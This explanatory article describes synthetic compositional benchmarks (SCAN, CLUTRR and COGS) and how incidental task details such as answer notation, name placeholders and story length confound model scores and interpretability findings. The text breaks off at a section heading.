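# Synthetic compositional benchmarks as testbeds for interpretability, and how incidental task details confound their results

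## What synthetic compositional benchmarks are and why researchers use them

A synthetic compositional benchmark is a collection of test items that a computer program generates from a small set of rules. Researchers use it to test whether a machine-learning model can combine familiar parts in ways that were not in its training data. The items may be toy commands, simple sentences paired with formulas, family puzzles or sums. These tasks are useful because the experimenters know which parts exist, how they combine, what the right answer is, and which examples went into training. In much of the recent work, researchers study transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and examine the computation inside the network as well as its score.

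### Familiar parts, new combinations

Suppose a learner knows that the command "jump" calls for the action JUMP, that "walk" calls for WALK, and that "walk twice" calls for WALK WALK. If the learner has worked out what "twice" does, it can respond to "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP without having seen an example of that command. This illustrates the principle of compositionality. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) says, roughly, that the meaning of a phrase is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way syntax combines them. A new combination of known parts therefore already has a definite meaning. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle a combination correctly when each of its parts occurred in training but the combination did not.

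The commands above come from SCAN, a benchmark that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Since the 1980s, Jerry Fodor and other critics had argued that neural networks only learn associations, and so are poor models of a mind that recombines its concepts almost algebraically. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice and then dax again". Lake and Baroni built SCAN to be simple enough to show whether a network could do the same.

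SCAN has 13 input words, six output actions and 20,910 commands. A phrase-structure grammar (rules for which words can form which phrases) generates the commands, and an interpretation function maps each one to a single action sequence. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, while "around left" produces a left turn followed by the action, four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to. "And" joins two action sequences in the order they are written, and "after" joins them in reverse.

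In the command "jump around left after jump twice", the part following "after" is carried out first, so the correct output is JUMP JUMP followed by LTURN JUMP four times. A learner that had seen "jump" only as a one-word command could still get this right if it had learned "around left", "twice" and "after" from commands with other verbs.

### From rules to a test

To turn the rules into a test, designers use a generator, a program that samples from the rules and outputs items with their correct answers. They then divide the items into training data, an *in-distribution test* and a *generalisation split*. The in-distribution test contains further items from the same distribution as the training data, and it measures whether the model has learned the task at all. The generalisation split contains items of a kind that the designers deliberately kept out of training.

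What a benchmark tests depends on how its designers divide the data between training and test, and Lake and Baroni split SCAN in several ways. One split randomly assigns 80% of the commands to training and the rest to the test. Every test command is new as a whole, but its parts appear in training. For example, both halves of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" appear 83 times in the training commands. In a second split, the model trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and is tested on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The split closest to the "dax" example includes "jump" in the training data only as a bare command, alongside the full range of commands for the other verbs. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains that, to succeed, the model must extend to "jump" what it learned about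 "walk", "run" and "look".

Words are not essential. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, used strings of arbitrary symbols and a stock of functions that rearrange or replace those symbols. The input names a series of functions and then gives the string x to which they apply, and the correct output is

F_L(… F₂(F₁(x)) …),

where L is the number of functions in the chain. In one set-up the chain has five places, and each place has four functions of its own plus an identity function, which does nothing. If every function keeps to its own place, there are five choices at each step and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. If any of the 21 distinct functions may stand anywhere, there are 21⁵, or about four million. A model could hardly memorise its way through four million chains from a small training set, so success on chains absent from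 training is decent evidence that it composes.

### How a transformer processes a sequence

A transformer receives its input as *tokens*, which may be words, fragments of words or single symbols, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It also needs information about the order of the tokens, which it gets from *positional embeddings*, vectors that represent each token's position in the sequence. In one common design, the model learns a separate vector for each position.

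The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe a running internal state, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network (MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at each position separately. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

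h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Each component only adds to the stream, so the final state equals the initial vectors plus the sum of all the contributions, and researchers can ask what a single component contributed. An output layer converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to select the next token of the answer. Models for translation-like tasks often have two stacks, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output.

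A model trained *from scratch* starts with random parameters and learns only from the benchmark's data. A *pretrained* model has already learned from a large body of text. Wu and colleagues avoided pretraining because outside text might contain information relevant to the generalisation split, which would make a good score weaker evidence of generalisation.

Researchers in this literature often use three techniques to examine a model's internal state. *Probing* trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input from the state. High accuracy shows that the state contains the information, though the model may never use it. The *logit lens* applies the output layer to the state at an intermediate layer to get a provisional answer, but that state may not yet be in a form the output layer can decode properly. *Causal patching*, called activation patching in the survey, copies an internal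 state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Because patching is an intervention, it can give evidence about causes, while probing and the logit lens on their own find correlations.

### Why interpretability researchers choose these tasks

When a large language model answers an unusual question correctly, it may have composed the answer or recalled something similar. Ramesh and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for using synthetic data. Researchers generally do not know what the pretraining corpus contained, so they cannot tell which combinations were new. They also cannot be sure that a prompt brings out an ability the model has. With a synthetic task, they can list every training example and specify the request unambiguously.

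Knowing the correct procedure is even more useful when researchers study a model's internals. Any system that solves "jump around left after jump twice" by the rules has to establish which verb goes with which modifier and which half comes first. Researchers can look for these specific intermediate results in the residual stream. The search is worthwhile because the model may have found another route to the same answer. Nobody can write down a comparable list of steps for summarizing a news article.

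The rules also yield matched inputs. "Jump twice" and "walk twice" have the same length and differ in one word, and their answers differ predictably. If a researcher copies a state from the "jump" run into the "walk" run and the output changes to JUMP JUMP, that state evidently controls which verb the model acts on. Two passages of ordinary text that differ in one respect usually differ in several others, which makes the results of this kind of patching much harder to interpret.

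Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CLUTRR* that most ordinary language datasets also make it hard to isolate one skill, because they mix several challenges, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and knowing facts about the world. CLUTRR, their benchmark of kinship puzzles, has a generator that controls how many facts a reader must combine, so the experimenter can raise the difficulty one step at a time.

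Small models can also be retrained quickly. The transformer in Wu and colleagues' experiments had about four million parameters and trained in 0.3 to 3 hours on a single graphics card, and they repeated each experiment with 20 random starting points. Lake and Baroni trained 180 network configurations, five times each, for every experiment. Such short training times let researchers change a single feature of the data, retrain, and see whether the result changes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that machine learning traditionally relied on controlled experiments of this kind, run at the scale researchers cared about. This is rarely practical for the largest models, so researchers often have to use a small model instead.

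### Incidental details and confounds

Every generated task involves choices that the skill under test does not dictate. In SCAN, the answer to "jump left" is LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni mention an alternative that attaches the direction to the movement, as in JUMP[L], but they chose separate turning actions because these make the interpretation function considerably simpler. Either notation could test whether a model recombines known words, but the choice changes the length of the answers and the set of output symbols a network has to learn to produce.

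An *incidental detail* is a feature of a task that designers could change without changing the skill they want to measure. Wu and colleagues use the term for features of COGS, a benchmark in which models translate sentences into formulas. One example is how the variables in those formulas are numbered. The order of the digits in addition problems is also an incidental detail.

Such details would be harmless if they affected all items equally, but they can act as a *confound*, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could explain the result instead. SCAN's split by length contains one. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" belongs to the test set because it needs 25 actions. But the training commands also never join an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase. If a model gets the command wrong, the cause may be the length of the answer or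 the unfamiliar pairing, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Confounds also affect analysis of a model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which may be picking up word frequency because the two are correlated. Researchers occasionally build in a confound on purpose. Ramesh and colleagues tied functions to fixed positions in the chain, imitating how web text shows multiplication mostly with short numbers. They could then test whether a model applies a function in a position where it had never seen that function.

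### Three kinds of validity

An experiment has *internal validity* if it isolates the cause of its result. For instance, a researcher who attributes errors on long SCAN commands to the length of the answers first has to rule out the unfamiliar pairings as the cause.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the skill it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that "construct" is a social-science term for a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Suppose a test of sentence meaning marks a formula wrong because it has y where the reference has x, although both formulas mean the same thing. That test partly measures conformity to a notation. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised an early objection of this type to SCAN, arguing that the benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalisation.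 One classical check is to compare scores across tests. Tests of the same skill should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with tests of unrelated skills. However, nobody has a complete method for establishing construct validity, and the problem is general enough that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks to see how well their designs support the claims people make from the scores.

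*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other tasks, data and models. For example, a mechanism found in a four-million-parameter transformer trained only on SCAN may not exist in a commercial language model.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "internal validity" for the reliability of a measurement, which suffers when a benchmark has too few items or wrong labels. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats construct validity as a form of external validity. The distinctions matter more than the labels because a study can have one kind of validity and lack another. For example, an experiment may show conclusively that a change of notation changed the scores, but not how well either score measures language understanding.

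Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that any larger scientific conclusion needs further assumptions, which researchers should state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about claims about mechanisms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A patching experiment supports a claim about the effect of an edit over a set of prompts, and extending that claim to other prompts requires separate evidence. Some work on synthetic tasks acknowledges this limit. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method for extracting short, readable programs from transformers that had each learned a single synthetic task. The paper calls it plausible that language models, which learn many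 tasks at once, contain separate sub-programs for different tasks, but leaves testing this to future research.

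## CLUTRR: kinship puzzles with a set number of reasoning steps

CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning) is a collection of short stories about invented families. Each story mentions several family relations, and the model has to chain them together to name an unstated relation between two characters. Each relation in the chain is a *hop*, and k is the number of hops.

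Sinha and colleagues designed CLUTRR to test two abilities at once. A model had to extract the relations from prose and infer from examples, without being given the rules, how relations combine, for instance that a mother's father is a grandfather.

### From a family tree to a story

The generator starts by building a random family. Settings such as the maximum number of children and the chance that a person is married control the family's shape. The family graph initially contains only basic links such as parent and child. The generator then applies its kinship rules repeatedly to add the grandparents, uncles and other relations that follow from those links. Finally, it picks one relation at random from the completed graph as the target, which is the answer to the puzzle.

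The program then uses *backward chaining*, working from a conclusion back to premises, to find k facts that together imply the target. It replaces the target with two facts that imply it under one of the rules, picks one of those facts to replace in the same way, and so on. Unlike an ordinary proof search, which stops as soon as it has a proof, it runs for a fixed number of rounds to produce a chain of the chosen length.

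There are 16 rules, and each turns two relations into one. Write child(X, Y) for "Y is a child of X", and likewise for the other relations. Two of the rules are then

child(X, Z) and sibling(Z, Y) → child(X, Y)

child(X, Z) and child(Z, Y) → grandchild(X, Y).

The rules ignore gender. The program chooses between "grandson" and "granddaughter" afterwards by looking up the gender of Y.

In one of the paper's stories, which has k = 3, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. He rings his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The solver has to work out how Jim is related to Brett. The story gives Frank's father, so the solver first reverses that relation to get child(Brett, Frank). Together with sibling(Frank, Boyd), the first rule gives child(Brett, Boyd). Together with child(Boyd, Jim), the second rule gives grandchild(Brett, Jim), and since Jim is male the answer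 is "grandson". A solver that instead starts by combining sibling(Frank, Boyd) with child(Boyd, Jim) finds that Jim is Frank's nephew but can't continue, because the list has no rule for the nephew of one's child.

The last step turns the facts into prose. Sinha and colleagues paid crowd workers to write short stories around sets of one, two or three facts, and had other workers review them. They collected 6,016 paraphrases, about 19 for each possible combination of facts, and used the 79% that all reviewers approved. Two paraphrases of the same facts share only about a fifth of their words on average. Longer chains have too many combinations to write up by hand, so the program takes short paraphrases, swaps in new names and joins them end to end, which makes a ten-hop story a series of short anecdotes that share some characters.

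Researchers who want cleaner inputs can state each fact in one plain sentence, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) does in its stories for studying how models use their layers.

### Blocking shortcuts

Much of CLUTRR's design is meant to keep other features of the text from giving away the answer, which would let a model score well without chaining kinship relations.

Names come at random from a list of 300 common ones, so a name carries no information about who is related to whom. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues also replaced every name with a numbered placeholder, drawn at random for each story. The random draw matters because a model could learn patterns in the numbering if the first person in a story were always number 1.

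The model also receives the two people instead of a worded question, because the wording of a question can hint at its answer. It then picks one of 22 relation words.

The remaining safeguards are generalisation splits. Sinha and colleagues kept 20% of the paraphrases out of training, so test stories use unfamiliar prose. They also held out 10% of the possible combinations of facts, but only for chains longer than two hops, because each two-hop chain is itself a rule that a model could not learn without seeing it. In the hardest test, they trained models on stories with k = 2 and 3 (or 2, 3 and 4) and tested them on stories with up to ten hops.

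### The 2019 results

Most of the models in the original study took the stories as text. They included LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time; MAC, a network designed for multi-step reasoning; and BERT, an early pretrained transformer. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues trained a graph attention network, which received no text, only the true facts as a graph with people as nodes and relations as edges. Each model trained on 5,000 stories per value of k, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times with newly generated stories.

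The graph network was nearly perfect on unseen three-hop combinations. The best text model, an LSTM on top of BERT's word vectors, did much worse. Every model, including the graph network, got steadily worse as k rose beyond the training range. Adding four-hop stories to the training data improved all of them, the graph network most.

Another experiment added three types of facts that aren't needed for the answer. *Supporting* facts form a detour between two people on the chain. In Frank's story, for example, Brett might have a wife, Anna, who is Boyd's mother. *Irrelevant* facts branch off from one end of the chain, such as one about Jim's sister. *Disconnected* facts are about other people entirely. The scores below are for models trained on clean stories with two and three hops.

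| Test stories | LSTM with attention | MAC | BERT with LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| With supporting facts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| With disconnected facts | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

BERT without the LSTM scored only 0.37 on clean stories. This is weak evidence about BERT, though, since its own parameters stayed frozen throughout.

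The graph network's fall from 1.00 to 0.24 is the most striking number here. A clean story is a single path from one person to the other, and a supporting detour turns part of that path into a loop. The network had never seen a loop. When it trained on stories with supporting facts, it scored 0.98 on new ones of the same type, but then managed only 0.50 on stories with irrelevant facts, where it had to ignore a dead end. So a perfect score on clean stories did not mean that the network had learned a general procedure for kinship. It had learned one that worked for graphs of a certain shape. (The paper's discussion reports no drop at all for disconnected facts, which is generous given a fall to 0.80, although the spread between runs was large.)

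### What the gap was measuring

Much of the gap between the text models and the graph network in the clean scores came from the text models having to read unfamiliar sentences, so those scores do not establish that text models could not reason about families. Sinha and colleagues checked this by rerunning the generalisation test with the same paraphrases in training and test, while keeping the combinations of facts new. All the text models became competitive with the graph network.

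The rerun is itself confounded, because it also cut the paraphrases to 20% of the full set. The text models therefore had wording that was both familiar and less varied, and the result cannot show which helped more. Either way, the language rather than the kinship reasoning had limited their performance.

A rerun of the noise experiments with simple template sentences supports the same interpretation. MAC's average score across noisy training and test conditions rose from 0.53 to 0.84, and the score of the LSTM with attention rose from 0.47 to 0.83. The graph network, which never saw the sentences, stayed at 0.82. BERT with an LSTM improved less, from 0.43 to 0.60, so not every text model caught up with the graph network.

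CLUTRR's overall score depends on both reading and reasoning, so a low score on its own is poor evidence of weak reasoning. This doesn't make CLUTRR a bad test of language understanding, which includes reading unfamiliar prose.

The LSTM with attention improved from 0.58 to 0.76 when the stories included supporting facts, even though the puzzles could be solved without them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences revealed the characters' gender. This is plausible because "grandson" and "granddaughter" require the same chain of reasoning, so the model needs the person's gender to choose between them. Placeholders had replaced the names that would normally indicate gender, but a sentence about Jim and "his" sister restores that information. If they are right, the placeholders, which were meant to prevent shortcuts, created a new difficulty unrelated to combining relations. Scoring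 the answers with gendered pairs merged would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

**Length.** A story with more hops also has more sentences, more characters and more joins between unrelated anecdotes, and any of these could explain why accuracy falls as k grows. (Length causes similar trouble in COGS.) The noise table helps somewhat, because extra facts lengthen a story without adding a hop, and some text models handled them well. But those facts may also have revealed gender, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. The graph network provides better evidence that the length of the prose can't be the only cause, because it got worse on longer chains without reading any text.

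### How people did

Sinha and colleagues also tested crowd workers, who solved 85% of two-hop stories and 77% of three-hop stories, but only 48%, 42% and 41% of those with four, five and six hops. A separate group of experts, given pen, paper and unlimited time, solved every puzzle.

The crowd workers had up to 30 minutes per puzzle but took an average of 1 minute 23 seconds, while the experts took about six minutes. The paper describes the crowd workers as short of time, but any time pressure probably came from being paid by the task. The two groups also differed in expertise and presumably in motivation, so the gap between their scores isn't due to time alone. The experts' perfect score is the useful finding, because it shows that a careful reader can recover the answer from the text in puzzles of up to six hops. Nobody in this study tried longer stories or stories with noise.

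### Where CLUTRR stands now

In 2019, models had to learn the kinship rules from CLUTRR's training stories. Today's language models have already learned about kinship in pretraining and usually answer without training on CLUTRR, so the benchmark now tests only whether they can read the story and chain the relations correctly.

Recent studies also use different test data, so their scores can't be combined into a single ranking. The public release has one test file for models trained on two and three hops (1,146 stories) and another for models trained on two to four (1,048 stories). Both go up to ten hops. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) uses the file for two to four hops, and its current version includes GPT-5. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses both files. *Reason Popper-ly*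 (Chen and Ma, 2026) uses its own sample of 3,073 stories with two to ten hops. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,361 questions with two to eight hops and gives the models facts instead of stories.

| Study | Test data | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | File for training on 2–4 hops | GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 28.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same file | GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 73.2% |
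| Mohsenvand | Same file | Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 33.3% |
| Mohsenvand | Same file | Qwen2.5-7B with an added chaining layer | 64.6% |
| Mohsenvand | File for training on 2–3 hops | Qwen2.5-7B with an added chaining layer | 66.6% |
| Chen and Ma | Own sample, 2–3 hops | GPT-5.4 | 89.2% |
| Chen and Ma | Own sample, 8–10 hops | GPT-5.4 | 59.9% |
| Jwa and colleagues | Own selection, 2–8 hops, facts only | Seven open models, no reasoning phase | 53.0% |

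Accuracy still drops sharply as the number of hops grows. Between the shortest and longest chains, GPT-5.4 lost about 29 points in Chen and Ma's tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86.8% to 56.9%. This also helps explain GPT-5's overall score of 73.2%, which mostly reflects long chains because nearly four-fifths of the stories in that test file have five hops or more.

Accuracy also depends on how much a model reasons before answering. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to medium, its accuracy on the same stories rose from 28.6% to 73.2%. Even at minimal effort, a prompt with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning brought it to 55.2%. *PBEBench* (2025) found that reasoning models generally did better on CLUTRR than other models. However, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models peaked at medium effort, mainly because at high effort more of their chains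 of thought never reached an answer. *SLR* (2025) found that training on a different synthetic logic benchmark raised CLUTRR accuracy by an average of 6.6 points.

#### Reading or reasoning, again

The question raised in 2019, whether the errors come from reading or from reasoning, is still open, and the answer seems to depend on the system.

Mohsenvand separated reading the relations from chaining them. A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the relation between each pair of people whose names appear near each other, and a small trained layer chains these relations. When this layer received the true family graph, it got 1,039 of 1,048 stories right. It had learned exactly the 62 rules that the benchmark uses once gender is included, and its nine errors were all on short stories in which those rules allow two different answers. He had scored four earlier versions of the graph-based system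 on the same test stories, so this result is somewhat optimistic. When the same layer received the relations that the language model read from the text, it got only 34.6% of stories right. The language model identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also reported a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate, and these false relations spread through the chain.

Giving uncertain readings less weight partly fixed this, raising accuracy to 56.5%. Each relation carries a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the language model assigns to it, and the answer is the relation whose derivation has the lowest total penalty across its steps. Training the reading step on the final answers raised accuracy to 64.6% but made the reading itself worse. A researcher who looked only at the score would have thought the reading had improved, but the trained reader correctly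 named fewer of the stated relations than before, between 76.5% and 79.1%. It had started to use relation words that no story contained as codes of its own, which the rule table then combined into the right answer.

The open models that Jwa and colleagues tested still averaged about 53% when they received all the facts of a story directly instead of in prose, so they evidently had trouble combining relations as well as extracting them. However, they had to answer without reasoning first, which the GPT-5 results suggest is a severe handicap.

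Chen and Ma's program checks each inference in a model's written reasoning against a table of kinship rules, corrects the first invalid step, and has the model continue from there. On chains of eight to ten hops, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.9% to 75.1%. A simpler pipeline, in which the model only extracted the facts and a program did all the chaining, reached 69.5%. A frontier model therefore makes both reading and reasoning errors, and on long chains a perfect reasoner using the facts the model extracted would still fail on nearly a third of the stories.

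#### New incidental details

Some features of CLUTRR that were harmless in 2019 may no longer be. The older models received placeholders, while a language model usually receives names, which it already associates with genders. In one example story from the prompts that Zhang and colleagues list, Michael takes his wife Henry to dinner. In another story in their paper, the mother of a character called Friend helps "him" with "his" homework. The language model extracted the mother correctly but recorded Friend's gender as unknown.

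The kinship rules are also simpler than real kinship. Under one rule, the uncle of a person's child is that person's brother. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Marion is the sister of Edd, Edd is Washington's father and Bird is Washington's uncle, and the expected answer is that Bird is Marion's brother. But Bird could just as well be the brother of Washington's mother. A model trained on CLUTRR would learn the convention, while a pretrained model might be marked wrong for considering the mother's side of the family. Part of the gain that Chen and Ma report could come from matching CLUTRR's conventions, since they checked their rule table against its rules and used those rules to fill gaps in the table. The published scores do not show how large this effect is.

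Test conditions vary in other ways. Zhang and colleagues removed the brackets that mark names in the original data and phrased the query as a question ("How should x address y?"), which undoes one of the 2019 safeguards. They also let a method give several answers and counted it as correct if any of them matched, whereas Chen and Ma required a single label. According to *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), presentation affects how language models reason about kinship, so such differences may well affect the scores.

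The figures for GPT-5.4 may not be the limit of current models either. Mohsenvand gave the newer GPT-6 Astra 128 problems from CLRS-30, a benchmark of textbook algorithms, many of which also require long chains of exact steps, and it solved 127. That was a different task with cleanly formatted inputs, so the result doesn't show how well the model would read a ten-hop story made of crowd-written anecdotes.

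## COGS: how the notation of the answers produced the failures

In COGS (COmpositional Generalization Challenge based on Semantic Interpretation), a model translates an English sentence into a formula for its meaning, called the *logical form*. Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced the benchmark because SCAN's commands cover too little English grammar to test many of the generalisations that people make. Most neural networks that write the formula one symbol at a time scored at or near zero on the parts of COGS that involve new sentence structures. Wu and colleagues argued that incidental details of the formulas largely caused these failures. They were right about some of the failures, but several of their experiments changed more than the notation.

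Kim and Linzen wrote a grammar that generates sentences from 403 common nouns, 100 first names and 113 verbs. They sampled 30,000 sentences, put 24,000 into the training data and divided the rest equally between a development set and an in-distribution test. The training data also includes 155 other examples, most of which give the meaning of a single word. The generalisation set has 21 splits of 1,000 sentences each, and the same trained model is tested on all of them.

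### Reading a logical form

The sentence "A dog found the cake" has this logical form:

`*cake(x_4); dog(x_1) AND find.agent(x_2, x_1) AND find.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Each `x` with a number is a variable that stands for a thing or an event. The number is the position of the word that introduces it, counting from zero, so "A" is 0, "dog" is 1, "found" is 2, "the" is 3 and "cake" is 4. `dog(x_1)` therefore means x_1 is a dog, and `*cake(x_4)` means x_4 is the cake. The asterisk represents "the". Nouns with an asterisk go at the front, and a semicolon separates them from the rest.

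The verb contributes x_2, the event of finding. `find.agent(x_2, x_1)` means that the dog did the finding, and `find.theme(x_2, x_4)` means that the cake was found. `AND` joins the statements, which are ordered by variable number.

Names have no variable of their own, so the answer for "Emma ate the cake" contains the statement `eat.agent(x_1, Emma)`. A phrase that modifies a noun adds a statement containing `nmod` (short for "nominal modifier"). In the answer for "Noah ate the cake on the plate", `cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)` means that the cake is on the plate.

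All the variables are bound, so the formula means only that some dog and some event fit the description. Replacing x_1 with x_7 throughout would not change that meaning. But Kim and Linzen scored answers by exact match, so an otherwise correct formula counts as wrong if its variables are renamed or its statements are in a different order.

COGS numbers variables by position for a sensible reason. Long sentences need more variables than short ones, and neural networks are bad at producing labels they have never seen. With arbitrary names such as x, y and z, a model would have no way to predict the next one. With position numbers, it can at least learn that the word at position i goes with the number i.

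### Known structures and new ones

Eighteen of the splits are *lexical*, meaning that they put a word into a familiar structure where the model has not seen it before. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Another split uses the name "Paula" in full sentences, although in training it appears only as a single word with the logical form `Paula`. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this kind of generalisation to filling in fixed templates.

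The remaining three splits are *structural*, meaning that the arrangement of phrases is itself new:

- **Modified subjects.** In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".
- **Nested clauses.** Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Test sentences have between three and twelve.
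- **Nested modifiers.** The same limits apply to phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table".

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer, an LSTM that read the sentence from left to right, and an LSTM that read it in both directions, each five times from scratch.

| Model | In-distribution test | All 21 splits | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
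| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, one direction | 99% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| LSTM, both directions | 99% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lexical scores varied widely. The transformer scored 99% on verbs it had to turn from active into passive, and 0% on sentences with "Paula". When the training data included 100 examples of each test word instead of one, the transformer's overall accuracy rose to 63%, but its score on modified subjects stayed at zero. A transformer almost five times as large did worse on average, at 20%, although its results varied so much between runs that the average means little.

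Later models mostly solved the lexical splits. Wu and colleagues collected results for nine systems. Some reached 95% or more on lexical generalisation, but all nine scored zero on sentences with modified subjects.

### From low scores to a claim about interpretation

Kim and Linzen concluded that composing structures is harder for these networks than placing words in known structures, and that doing well on COGS would require a stronger built-in bias towards sentence structure. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the networks cannot understand such sentences. That argument has two premises:

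1. The models fail to predict the logical forms of sentences with new structures.
2. Predicting logical forms measures whether a model can interpret sentences.

Therefore, the models cannot interpret sentences with new structures.

Wu and colleagues dispute the second premise. Many notations can express the same meanings, but COGS requires an exact match to one of them. A model could work out who ate what and still fail because it gave a variable the wrong number.

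The notation could have caused the failures, but showing that it did requires rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning, retraining the models and checking whether the scores change.

### How much of the failure came from training

The first premise also needs care, since a model may fail only because of how it was trained. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the transformer's overall accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% without changing the data.

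Most of the improvement came from training longer. Kim and Linzen used *early stopping*, which ends training once a model no longer improves on held-out data. That data came from the same distribution as the training data, and the models did almost perfectly on it long before they stopped improving on the generalisation set. Csordás and colleagues got 65% just by switching off early stopping in the original code.

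The rest came from adjusting a few settings, including the size of the word vectors relative to the positional embeddings. Three ways of scaling these vectors all gave 100% accuracy on in-distribution data, but between 62% and 80% on the generalisation set. In the original set-up, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

However, Csordás and colleagues had to look at generalisation scores to discover all this, because the in-distribution scores were useless for comparing set-ups. Their 81% therefore comes from settings chosen with some knowledge of the test. They recommend that future benchmarks include a separate validation set for generalisation.

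Poor training explains many of the lexical failures, but these particular fixes did not improve the structural scores. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the improved transformer got 95% on the lexical splits and still 0% on all three structural ones. This is hard to see in the overall score because 18 of the 21 splits are lexical, so a model that fails every structural item can still reach 86%.

### Deleting two symbols

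To avoid the problem with early stopping, Wu and colleagues trained every model for a fixed number of passes through the data. They trained their four-million-parameter transformer and an LSTM with about nine million parameters from scratch, each with 20 random seeds. The transformer's baseline score was 81.3% overall, so the gains below are in addition to those from better training.

The models see a COGS variable such as x_3 as three separate tokens, `x`, `_` and `3`. In their simplest experiment, Wu and colleagues deleted the first two, which are the same for every variable and carry no information. The sentences and their meanings did not change. The table shows the three lexical splits they found most demanding, all of which involve names.

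| Split | Transformer, original | Transformer, `x _` deleted | LSTM, original | LSTM, `x _` deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name seen as subject, tested as object | 74.4% | 91.9% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Name seen alone, tested as object | 62.4% | 81.1% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Name seen alone, tested as subject | 97.6% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 76.5% |
| All 21 splits | 81.3% | 83.6% | 32.1% | 34.9% |

Wu and colleagues propose an explanation based on *bigrams*, pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the original training formulas, a comma is followed by `x` 44,846 times but by `Emma`, the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. When the model reads "James rolled Paula" and has written `roll.theme(x_1,`, the next token should be `Paula`. But `Paula` has never followed a comma in training, and the model is strongly biased towards `x`. With `x _` removed from the formulas, commas come before numbers as often as they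 used to come before `x`, but those cases are spread over many different numbers, so no single wrong token is as strongly favoured as `x` was.

This fits a result that Kim and Linzen could not fully explain. Their transformer scored 87% when it had to move a common noun from object to subject but only 45% for a name, although names need fewer symbols. They suspected that frequency played a role.

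Still, the bigram explanation is a hypothesis, and it doesn't account for some of the results. A name also follows a comma when it is the subject, yet the transformer already scored 97.6% in that case. The LSTM didn't improve on names as objects. Removing more symbols doesn't always help, either. When Wu and colleagues also deleted the parentheses, the LSTM's overall score rose to 39.6%, but the transformer fell back from 81.1% to 71.2% on names seen alone and tested as objects (with a margin of about ten points either way).

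Only the notation changed, so it accounts for all of the transformer's gain of almost 19 points on that split, whatever the mechanism. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper against the second premise, but it is limited to lexical generalisation. Deleting tokens added only about two points to the transformer's overall score and made no significant difference to the structural splits.

### Longer strings without deeper nesting

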